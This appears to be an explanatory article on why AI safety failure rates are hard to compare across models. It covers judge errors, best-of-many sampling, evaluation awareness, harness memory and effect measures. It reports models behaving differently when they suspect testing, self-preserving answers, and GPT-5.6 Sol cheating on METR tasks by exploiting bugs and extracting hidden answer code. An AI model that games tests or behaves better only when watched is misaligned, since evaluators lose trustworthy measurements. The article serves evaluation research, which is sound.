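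Figures published at the time could not have supplied the missing rates. According to FAR.AI, OpenAI reported results for o1 both with and without safety measures, Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safety measures in place. A comparison of the Claude and Gemini figures would therefore have set a model with reduced refusals against one with its full safeguards.

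A model's name can be ambiguous in simpler ways. In the study by Deniz and colleagues, "GPT-5" refers to GPT-5 mini and "Claude-4.5" to Claude Haiku 4.5, according to the appendix. The study's headline results include a 21.7-point fall in privacy from GPT-4o to GPT-5. That compares a full-size model with a mini one, so newer training may not be the whole cause. The study also left the providers' content filters on, which affects the scores of hosted models. A failure rate is therefore usable only if it is reported with the model's exact version, size and stage of training, and any filters.

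Two versions of a model need to be tested together. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that an apparent 8.3-point difference in harmful behaviour between two conditions shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers measured both in the same session. An earlier judge had also flagged one behaviour about twice as often as it should have, and the size of the error varied between conditions. If a developer tests a model before safety training in March and after it in June, some of the measured improvement could come from changes in the test.

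### Evaluation awareness

Training can also affect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will understate how often it fails in ordinary use. Researchers mostly study verbalised awareness, where the model's written reasoning or response mentions the possibility of a test.

Evaluation awareness emerges during training, though some stages reduce it. The review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Bharadwaj and Kirk tracked it through the training stages of OLMo-3, an open model. It was negligible during pretraining, rose substantially with instruction tuning, fell when the model trained on preferences between responses, and rose again with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that extending that last stage alone roughly doubled it. In 2025, OpenAI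 and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that awareness increased a lot after reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. The model had received no training against scheming, so attempts to make it safer can't explain the increase.

According to the review, the evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave 55 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B and sampled 500 responses to each. The model refused in 34.7% of responses with no stated awareness, 42.6% of those in which it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% of those in which it wrote that the user was testing its safety limits. The overall refusal rate was 44.7%, so the failure rate was about 55%. It would have been about 65% if every response had been like those with no stated awareness.

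That 10-point difference probably overstates the effect. Zhuang and Aranguri chose the 55 requests because they produced the most awareness, and the most blatantly harmful requests may lead the model both to suspect a test and to refuse. Weighting each request equally shrinks the gap in refusal rates between no awareness and safety-related awareness from 45 points to 35. They also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning to check for a causal effect, but their paper is inconsistent about whether refusals rose or fell. Aranguri and Bloom found better causal evidence in another model, Kimi K2.5, where verbalised awareness raised the refusal rate.

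*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) changed awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B by steering, which means altering a model's internal activations while it runs. Steering away from awareness left the rate of self-preserving answers almost unchanged, while steering towards it cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. These results are compatible, because words that signal awareness appeared in only 0.8% of unsteered responses, which left little to remove. But steering towards awareness raised that figure only to 5.2%, and an increase of 4.4 points can't account for a 16.8-point fall in self-preservation. Either the model was often aware without mentioning it, or the steering also changed something else.

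Evaluators can also make the test more realistic without changing the model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) does this in two ways. A classifier checks each auditor message and flags implausible ones for rewriting, and Anthropic revised the written scenarios to include more concrete detail and less obvious opportunities to misbehave. On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced verbalised awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new scenarios alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so roughly half of the verbalised awareness remained with both changes.

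For most of the ten models that Anthropic tested, rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar. This is some evidence that the earlier rates weren't badly distorted, but a moderate distortion would be hard to see. If a share w of test conversations involves awareness, then

failure rate = w × rate when aware + (1 − w) × rate when unaware

Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when aware and 10% when unaware, and is aware in 30% of conversations. Its overall failure rate is 7.6%. Halving the share of conversations in which it is aware raises that rate to only 8.8%, even though the model fails five times as often when unaware. With 400 independent conversations, the margin of error would be more than twice as large as that change.

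The realistic scenarios also changed the test itself. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, whereas one would expect more if awareness of being tested had been holding them back. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later, among mundane material, and some models missed or ignored them. Lower awareness could therefore have raised the failure rate while missed opportunities lowered it by a similar amount. Greater realism could also change a comparison between Gemini and Claude, even if it had the same proportional effect on both, because they start with different levels of awareness. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned being tested more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but still much less often than recent Claude models.

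All of these measurements rely heavily on what models write. The review also describes a 2026 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored better on safety benchmarks without mentioning that they might be in a test. A developer whose training data includes papers about evaluation could get the same higher scores by accident, and counting how often models say they might be in a test wouldn't reveal it.

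## How much of a gap between two models comes from the test?

Two models can get different failure rates because they behave differently, or because the test measures them differently. In a 2024 paper, OpenAI researchers reported results for o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge found that o1 failed on about 12.5% of them and Claude on about 21%. In the paper's appendix, the rates based on a human count were 8% and 10%.

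Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, tested both gaps for significance. Two equally safe models would produce a gap as large as the one found by the automated judge only about 0.4% of the time, but a gap as large as the one found by human judges about 38% of the time. The automated figures are approximate because they read them off a chart, but the gap still shrinks from almost 9 points to 2 when people do the judging, which suggests that the automated judge produced about three quarters of the larger gap.

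Chouldechova and colleagues require a valid comparison to have conceptual coherence, meaning that the quantities being estimated are comparable, and measurement validity, meaning that each is measured soundly. A clinical trial would lack coherence if it compared how many patients were alive after two years on a new drug with how many were alive after three years on the old one. The new drug would look better even if it works no better, and recruiting more patients wouldn't fix that. The o1 comparison is coherent, since both rates estimate the same kind of thing, but it has a problem with measurement validity because the judge was less accurate for Claude than for o1.

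### One response or the best of many

The most common failure of coherence that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss is a difference in the number of tries. Their main example is a 2023 study of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, which reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The researchers collected one response to each request for the older method and 392 for the new one (8 under each of 49 sampling settings). A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. The 89% is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was a failure, while the 31% is the share for which a single response was.

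If each response to a request has the same chance p of being a failure, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one failure in K responses = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1%, this gives the 98% mentioned earlier for 392 responses, as well as 39% for 50 and 63% for 100.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of the sampling settings by repeating the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. The ASR for a single response stayed around 20% under nearly all of them, while the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to produce a failure, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, and a small chance per response often leads to at least one failure in 49 tries.

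They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one failure on 83% of them. An earlier study had compared 17 attack methods on the same model, also counting the best of about 50 tries, and the strongest had a reported attack success rate of 88%. The judges weren't identical, so the 5-point difference is approximate, but resending unmodified requests did about as well as the best attack and much better than most of the others.

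Failure rates for two models aren't comparable if one developer reports single responses and another reports the best of 100. Using the same number of tries for both models makes the rates comparable, but the result can still depend on the number chosen. Suppose model C has a 1% chance of failing on every request, while model D always fails on 2% of requests and never on the rest. D has the higher failure rate with one try per request, but with 100 independent tries, C fails at least once on about 63% of requests and D still fails on only 2%.

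| | One response per request | At least one failure in 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1% | 63% |
| Model D | 2% | 2% |

D's failure rate is twice C's with one response, and about one-thirtieth of C's with 100. Both columns are correct, but the first is more relevant to someone worried about ordinary users who ask once, and the second to someone worried about a persistent attacker. An evaluator who has only the first column can't work out the second, because a single average rate can't distinguish C's pattern from D's.

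### Judges that err more on one model

Measurement validity depends heavily on the judge. The earlier formula for a judge's errors can also be written as

judged rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the FPR is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show that two equally unsafe models can get quite different judged failure rates. In their example, both models have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the judged rates are 60% and 46%.

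These figures are enough to work out the judge's error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Judged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| Second model | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |

The judge wrongly flags more of the first model's responses and misses more of the second model's failures. The extra false flags on the first model offset the extra missed failures on the second, so checking only the judge's accuracy on each model would suggest that it treats them equally.

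Judges seem to err differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one rule-based and one built on GPT-4, often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for a harmful response. They rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an attack success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave them 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge changed which model looked safer.

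The largest comparison of judges comes from Beyer and colleagues, who ran 10 attacks on 25 models and had two widely used judges score more than 5 million responses. The judge with the stricter definition of failure gave lower ASRs. The difference between the judges reached 24 points for some models and varied clearly even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. Because the stricter judge doesn't lower every model's rate by the same amount, a gap of 10 or 15 points between two models could come mostly from the choice of judge. Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these responses, so they couldn't tell which judge was more accurate. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

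### Correcting a judged rate

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (judged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example above, it gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50% for the first model and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50% for the second, so the false gap disappears.

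The correction works only because it uses each model's own error rates. Suppose the evaluator had checked the judge on a mixed sample of responses from both models and found an average TPR of 83% and FPR of 23%. The corrected rates would be about 62% and 38%, which would widen the gap between two equally unsafe models from 14 points to 23.

The correction also gets less reliable as the TPR and FPR get closer together, because it divides any sampling error in the judged rate by the difference between them. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a margin of error of 4 points becomes nearly 7. If the two rates are equal, the judge flags acceptable responses as often as failures, so its verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

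A judge's errors are also harder to correct for when a model rarely fails. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and a model's true failure rate is 1%. The judged rate is then 5.85%, and most of it is false alarms. If the evaluator estimated the FPR from 200 hand-checked acceptable responses, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. With an FPR of 2%, the corrected failure rate would be 4.4%, and with an FPR of 8% it would be negative, which is impossible. To reduce the margin to 1 point, the evaluator would need to check about 1,800 acceptable responses, which may take more work than running the test.

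### Small differences between safe models

Comparisons between models can still need correcting for the judge's errors, even when the same judge scored them all. Suppose the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% scores two models with true failure rates of 2% and 1%, and its error rates are the same for both. The expected measured rates are 6.7% and 5.85%, so the first model appears to fail about 1.15 times as often as the second, when it actually fails twice as often.

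| | True rate | Judged rate |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 2% | 6.7% |
| Second model | 1% | 5.85% |
| Difference | 1 point | 0.85 points |
| Ratio | 2 | 1.15 |

The first model fails twice as often as the second but appears to fail only 15% more often, because false alarms add nearly 5 points to both rates. This hardly changes the difference between the rates but brings their ratio much closer to 1. The gap is also harder to detect. With this judge, it takes about 6,300 prompts per model for a 1-point gap to exceed its margin of error, compared with about 1,100 with a perfect judge.

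The two models are in the correct order in the table only because the judge's FPR is the same for both. If the FPR were 6% for the second model, that model's judged rate would be 6.8%, slightly worse than that of a model that fails twice as often. Evaluators rarely know a judge's FPR for each model to within a percentage point. A one-point difference would hardly matter if the failure rates were 20% and 40%, so comparisons are least reliable for the safest models.

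False alarms matter much more when a request counts as a failure if any one of many responses is flagged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. If a model gives 50 acceptable responses to each request, the judge will still count about 39% of the requests as failures, assuming its mistakes are independent. A judge that makes the same mistake every time it sees a certain kind of response would produce fewer false failures overall, but they would be concentrated in certain requests. In either case, the judge's error rate on single responses can't be used directly to correct a failure rate based on 50 responses per request.

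### Three scorers, one set of attacks

The main experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice of scorer can matter. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 harmful requests, and scored the responses in three ways. A keyword rule counted a response as a failure unless it contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each response a risk score. A larger model, Qwen3 30B, followed published instructions to judge whether each response was a refusal and, if not, to rate how specific and convincing it was.

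One class of attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Across 150 request-model pairs, its ASR was 96.0% under the keyword rule, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3 30B. This was the highest ASR of the eight attacks under the first two scorers and the lowest under the third.

Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counted these as failures because they contained no refusal. They therefore add to the 96% failure rate, though they mostly reflect misunderstanding rather than willingness to help.

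Which scorer is stricter depends on the attack, though. An attack that presents the request as part of a story had an ASR of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under Qwen3 30B, while for translation the classifier gave the higher rate. No fixed factor can therefore convert one scorer's rates into another's.

The models themselves kept the same order. These are averages over the eight attacks, calculated from the published results:

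| | Keyword rule | Classifier | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |

Vicuna is the easiest to attack and Llama 2 the hardest under all three scorers, but the gap between them is 42 points under the first scorer, 13 under the second and 37 under the third. Vicuna's attack success rate is about twice Llama 2's under the first two scorers and almost five times as high under the third. These results support the claim that Vicuna is less safe than Llama 2, but how much less safe depends on the scorer.

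Averaging over attacks may also hide changes in how the models rank. Under one attack, in which another model repeatedly revises the request, Llama 2 had the highest ASR of the three models when the classifier judged the responses (60%, against 44% for Vicuna) and the lowest when Qwen3 30B judged them (8%, against 34% for Vicuna). With 50 requests, chance could explain the 16-point gap but probably not the 26-point gap.

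The number of responses per request also affected the measured failure rate. When Llama 2 gave one response to each unmodified request, none of the three scorers found a failure. When it gave 100, the share of requests with at least one apparent failure was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier, 50% under Qwen3 30B and 42% in an informal manual check. Some of those responses were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request, but the manual check suggests that much of the increase was real.

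Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment only once and claim no statistical significance, but for some attacks the scorers differ by too much for sampling error to explain. They also had no independent human labels to check Qwen3 30B against, so its 2.7% may not be right, although the translated requests make it more credible than 96%. Two of the three models date from 2023, and newer models might give clearer responses that scorers disagree about less.

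### Requests and technical set-up

A judge can apply its rule correctly and still count harmless answers as failures if the requests themselves aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a well-known study had used to test for forbidden political activities. Only one asked for something that would clearly have broken the OpenAI policy the study cited, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Many asked only whether the model could do something, such as write scripts for a campaign. The study had reported an attack success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

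Harmless requests in a test can also distort the gap between models. Suppose a fifth of the requests are harmless, but the test counts every answer as a failure. A model that refuses only the harmful requests would have a failure rate of 20%, and a model that refuses everything would have a rate of 0%. The second model would look safer only because it refuses harmless requests.

Technical details that papers often leave out can matter as much. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 requests and changed one detail at a time:

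| Set-up | ASR |
|---|---|
| Reference version | 77% |
| Different chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's) | 85% |
| Wider range of characters allowed in the attack | 73% |
| Model quantized to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

With 100 requests, the gap between two of these rates has a margin of error of about 11 points, so most of the individual changes could be due to chance. The 14-point difference between the chat template and quantization results probably isn't due to chance, and the 30-point drop without a system prompt clearly isn't. A competent researcher might use any of these versions. Two groups that test different models and make different choices here could easily find a gap of 10 points or more between models that are equally hard to attack.

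Some errors affect only certain models. Llama 2 begins each response with a whitespace token. After 250 steps, the same attack had succeeded on 91% of requests when the software handled this token correctly and on 63% when it ignored it. The bug would lower the measured success rate on Llama 2 by 28 points, but wouldn't affect results for models without the token. A researcher might not notice the error, because the token doesn't show up in the printed response.

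Many automated attacks also aim for a response that opens with a particular phrase. Beyer and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how naturally they use that phrase, even when answering a harmless request. A model that tends to word its agreement differently will be harder to attack this way, and so will look more robust than it is.

Beyer and colleagues also consider arguments for the current practice. Small test sets let researchers try more ideas, a large effect can show up even in noisy data, and other fields of machine learning have made progress with flawed measures. This is a reasonable defence of early research on attacks and safeguards, where an ASR might fall from 80% to 5%. It is a weaker defence of comparing two recent models whose failure rates are a few points apart.

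### What the model can remember during a test

When a model acts over many steps, an evaluator also needs a harness, the software that connects the model to the test and controls what it sees and remembers. ARC Prize recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The benchmark measures ability, so higher scores are better, but agents in safety tests also run in harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all developers' models and carries over only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

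These are the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by how much reasoning the evaluator asked for:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than 1 point in the Provider Adapter, where the scores were already close to the ceiling. An evaluator who used only the Provider Adapter would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters for these games.

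Many news reports, including one from the technology news site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later explained that Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra leads by 54.9 points instead of 92.1, so the change of harness accounts for the other 37.2 points.

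That division takes the difference between the models in the Standard harness, then adds the effect of the Provider Adapter on Astra. We could also start with the effect of the Provider Adapter on Sol, then add the difference between the models in the Provider Adapter. If Sol scored 30% there (an invented figure), the harness would account for 22.2 points of the gap and the models for 69.9. The harness's share would then be 24%, compared with 40% by the first method. When a change in the test affects two models differently, there is no single answer to how much of the gap comes from the test.

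Sol seems to gain from a more helpful harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company retained the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI argues that these settings give a fairer picture because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use them. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also suggest that a more helpful harness raises scores.

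According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. It now plans to publish scores with and without these settings. It says that scores from the Standard harness compare models given the same minimal support, while scores from the Provider Adapter measure how well a model does with the support its developer designed for it. Someone choosing a model to use would probably care more about the Provider Adapter score.

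Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure in safety tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, an evaluator measuring toxic language in a product for Canada would need one definition of toxicity but different procedures for English and French. By the same reasoning, a safety test might give each agent the memory features it has in normal use. Without them, an agent that forgets its plan after every step may look safe only because it can't complete a misdeed.

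### Whether cheating counts as success

Scoring rules can also separate models that behave differently during the test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon: the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

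| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The differences are this large partly because a time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose that on tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 45% of attempts, cheats in 20% and fails in 35%. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 56% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out (45 out of 80), and 65% if cheating counts as success. These tasks are beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. If the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the rate can move the crossing point a long way.

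Each rule also estimates a different quantity. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task within the rules, which matters to someone who wants usable work. This probably understates ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success overstates ability at the intended task. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, and the honest attempts that remain may not be typical of those left out.

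Whether cheating counts as success affects Sol's position relative to other models because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. Under the usual rule, Sol's time horizon was about level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting cheating as success would raise Sol's time horizon much more than those of models that rarely cheat, so Sol could move well ahead.

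METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a clearer warning might have changed Sol's result without making the model more capable. The interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't reflect this uncertainty or the uncertainty over which rule to use. Its upper end is eight times its lower end, while switching from the strictest rule to the most lenient multiplies the estimate by more than twenty.

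## On which scale should the effect of a condition be compared?

A treatment can seem to affect one model more than another simply because of how the effect is calculated, even if the test measures both models perfectly. Suppose a new system prompt cuts a model's failure rate from 40% to 20%. An evaluator could call this a drop of 20 percentage points or a halving of the failures. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who expects the same effect in another model has to decide whether that means the same drop in percentage points or the same proportional drop.

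With p₀ for the base rate and p₁ for the failure rate under treatment, the usual measures are:

- The risk difference is p₁ − p₀, which is −20 points here.
- The risk ratio is p₁ / p₀, or 0.5.
- The odds ratio divides the odds under treatment by the odds in the control condition. Odds are p/(1 − p), the number of failures for each non-failure. They fall from 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the odds ratio is 0.375.
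- The log-odds shift is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, or −0.98. It is 0 when a treatment has no effect, and a treatment that took the rate from 20% back to 40% would have a shift of +0.98.

A less common measure is the ratio of non-failures, (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), which is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. Medical statisticians call it the survival ratio.

### Predicting the effect in another model

Suppose the evaluator wants to predict what the same system prompt will do in two other models, with base rates of 4% and 80%. The prediction depends on which measure stays constant:

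| Measure held constant | Base rate 4% | Base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference (−20 points) | −16% (impossible) | 60% |
| Risk ratio (0.5) | 2% | 40% |
| Odds ratio (0.375) | 1.5% | 60% |
| Ratio of non-failures (1.33) | −28% (impossible) | 73% |

The predictions for the model with the 80% base rate range from 40% to 73%, although all come from the same result in the first model. Two of the predictions for the model with the 4% base rate are below zero.

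The odds ratio never predicts an impossible failure rate, because any positive odds correspond to a rate between 0% and 100%. This isn't evidence that real treatments keep the odds ratio constant. The risk ratio gives possible predictions here only because the treatment lowers the failure rate. If a treatment instead doubled the failure rate from 20% to 40%, the risk ratio would predict a rate of 160% in the third model.

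When both rates are low, the odds almost equal the rates, so the risk ratio and the odds ratio give similar predictions (2% and 1.5% in the table). An evaluator comparing two very safe models can use either. The choice matters much more when one model fails often, as small models tend to do under attack.

### Twelve models, with plain and wrapped requests

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters on the same 400 harmful requests. The models received the plain requests in the control condition and the same requests wrapped in published templates meant to get past refusals in the treatment condition. The ratios in this table follow from the published rates, and Pal calculated the other measures.

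| Model | Plain | Wrapped | Difference (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 2.28 |
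| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 1.79 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 48.4 | 3.9 | 9.3 | 2.23 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8% | 25.4% | 20.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 1.91 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.0 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 2.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 1.8% | 12.0% | 10.2 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.0% | 13.4% | 11.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 2.03 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.8% | 9.4% | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 1.73 |

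Within the Qwen and Llama families, the larger models failed less often in both conditions. Size predicted failure rates poorly across families, since Phi-3.5-mini failed less often on the wrapped requests than Mixtral, which has about twelve times as many parameters.

Whether wrapping affects the smallest Qwen model more than the largest depends on the measure. The small model's increase is over five times the large model's (59.0 points against 10.8). By the risk ratio, the large model is slightly more affected (7.0 against 6.0). By the odds ratio, the small model is more affected again, but only by a factor of about 2.3 (18.1 against 7.9).

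Pal favours the log-odds shift because it varies much less than the risk difference. All twelve shifts lie between 1.7 and 2.9, while the differences range from 7.6 to 59.0 points. Pal objects to the risk ratio because it can't exceed 1/p₀, where p₀ is the failure rate on plain requests, so the maximum ratio is lower for models that already fail often. Llama-3.2-1B fails on 16% of plain requests, so its rate could rise at most 6.25-fold.

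The risk ratio is nevertheless the more uniform of the two in these data. The highest risk ratio is 1.8 times the lowest, and the highest odds ratio is 3.2 times the lowest. An evaluator who had tested only the smallest Qwen model would have made these predictions for the largest, given its base rate of 1.8%:

| Measure held constant | Predicted rate for Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|
| Risk difference | 60.8% |
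| Risk ratio | 10.8% |
| Odds ratio | 24.9% |
| Ratio of non-failures | 67.5% |
| *Measured rate* | *12.6%* |

Assuming a constant risk ratio gives the closest prediction, which is within the margin of error of the measured rate (9.7% to 16.2%). Assuming a constant odds ratio predicts twice the measured rate, which is still far closer than the other two predictions.

A small judge error could reverse this advantage. Pal recalculated the shifts with the judge-error formula, assuming that the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. This lowers the base rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 1.8% to 0.9% and doubles its risk ratio to 14.5. With the same correction for every model, the highest risk ratio is 3.6 times the lowest, and the highest odds ratio is still 3.2 times the lowest. Which measure looks more constant therefore depends on the judge's false-alarm rate,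 which nobody measured for these models.

The same correction nearly removes the difference between small and large models. Before the correction, the average shift was 2.33 in the six small models and 2.00 in the six large ones, a gap of 0.33 with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 0.7. Afterward, the averages are 2.59 and 2.56, a gap of 0.03. If the judge wrongly flagged more than about 1.8% of acceptable responses, false alarms would explain all the failures of the best models on plain requests, and it would be impossible to calculate their shifts.

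Even a fairly stable log-odds shift predicts failure rates only within a wide range. For a model with a base rate of 10%, a shift of 1.7 gives a failure rate of about 38% under wrapping, while a shift of 2.9 gives about 67%. Sampling error explains some of this spread. Qwen2.5-72B failed on only about 7 of the 400 plain requests, so the 95% interval for its odds ratio runs from about 3.5 to 17.5.

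The design also makes it hard to attribute the remaining differences to size. Pal worked alone during a hackathon, running the small models locally, compressed to 4 bits, and using hosted versions of the large ones. The models also had different sampling settings. One person rechecked about 80 responses per model and agreed with the judge least often on the models that failed most.

Many of the smallest Qwen model's responses were also incoherent. Pal subtracted every incoherent response from the failures under wrapping, which lowers that model's rate from 70.8% to 39.7%. Its odds ratio would then be about 4.9, below the large model's 6.9. This test is deliberately harsh, since Pal didn't measure incoherence on plain requests and so couldn't subtract it there. But whether the smallest model appears more vulnerable depends on how the evaluator scores incoherent responses.

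### The same problem in medicine

Doctors often apply trial results to patients whose risk differs from that of the trial participants, so medical statisticians have argued for decades about which measure of effect carries over best.

*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a treatment for high blood pressure. Over five years, it lowered the risk of stroke from 20% to 12% in one group of patients and from 1.5% to 0.9% in another. The risk ratio is 0.6 in both groups. The risk differences are 8 and 0.6 percentage points, so doctors would need to treat about 13 people to prevent one stroke in the first group and 167 in the second. The risk ratio is better for predicting the effect in a third group, but the risk difference is more useful for deciding who needs the treatment.

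Colnet and colleagues show that the risk difference is usually easier to carry over to a new population than other measures, and they don't conclude that the risk ratio is best in general. The risk difference requires adjusting only for characteristics that change the size of the effect, while the other measures generally also require adjusting for characteristics that change the base rate. Suppose longer prompts cause more failures, but a treatment lowers the failure rate by the same number of percentage points at every length. An evaluator could then predict the risk difference on new prompts without knowing their length.

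The advantage is smaller for outcomes that either happen or don't, because the same difference may not be possible at every base rate. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with Russian roulette. If one chamber in six is loaded, playing kills a sixth of the people who would otherwise have survived. In a group where nobody would otherwise die, the risk rises by 16.7 percentage points. In a group where half would die anyway, it rises by only 8.3 points. In both groups, playing multiplies the share who survive by 5/6.

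Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2018), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, explain when such a ratio stays constant. They point out that nobody has proposed a general biological mechanism that would keep the risk difference, risk ratio or odds ratio the same across populations. Instead, they describe a treatment by two chances. G is the chance that someone who would have had the bad outcome without treatment still has it with treatment. H is the chance that someone who would have avoided it still avoids it. For failure rates, this gives

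treated rate = G × base rate + (1 − H) × (1 − base rate)

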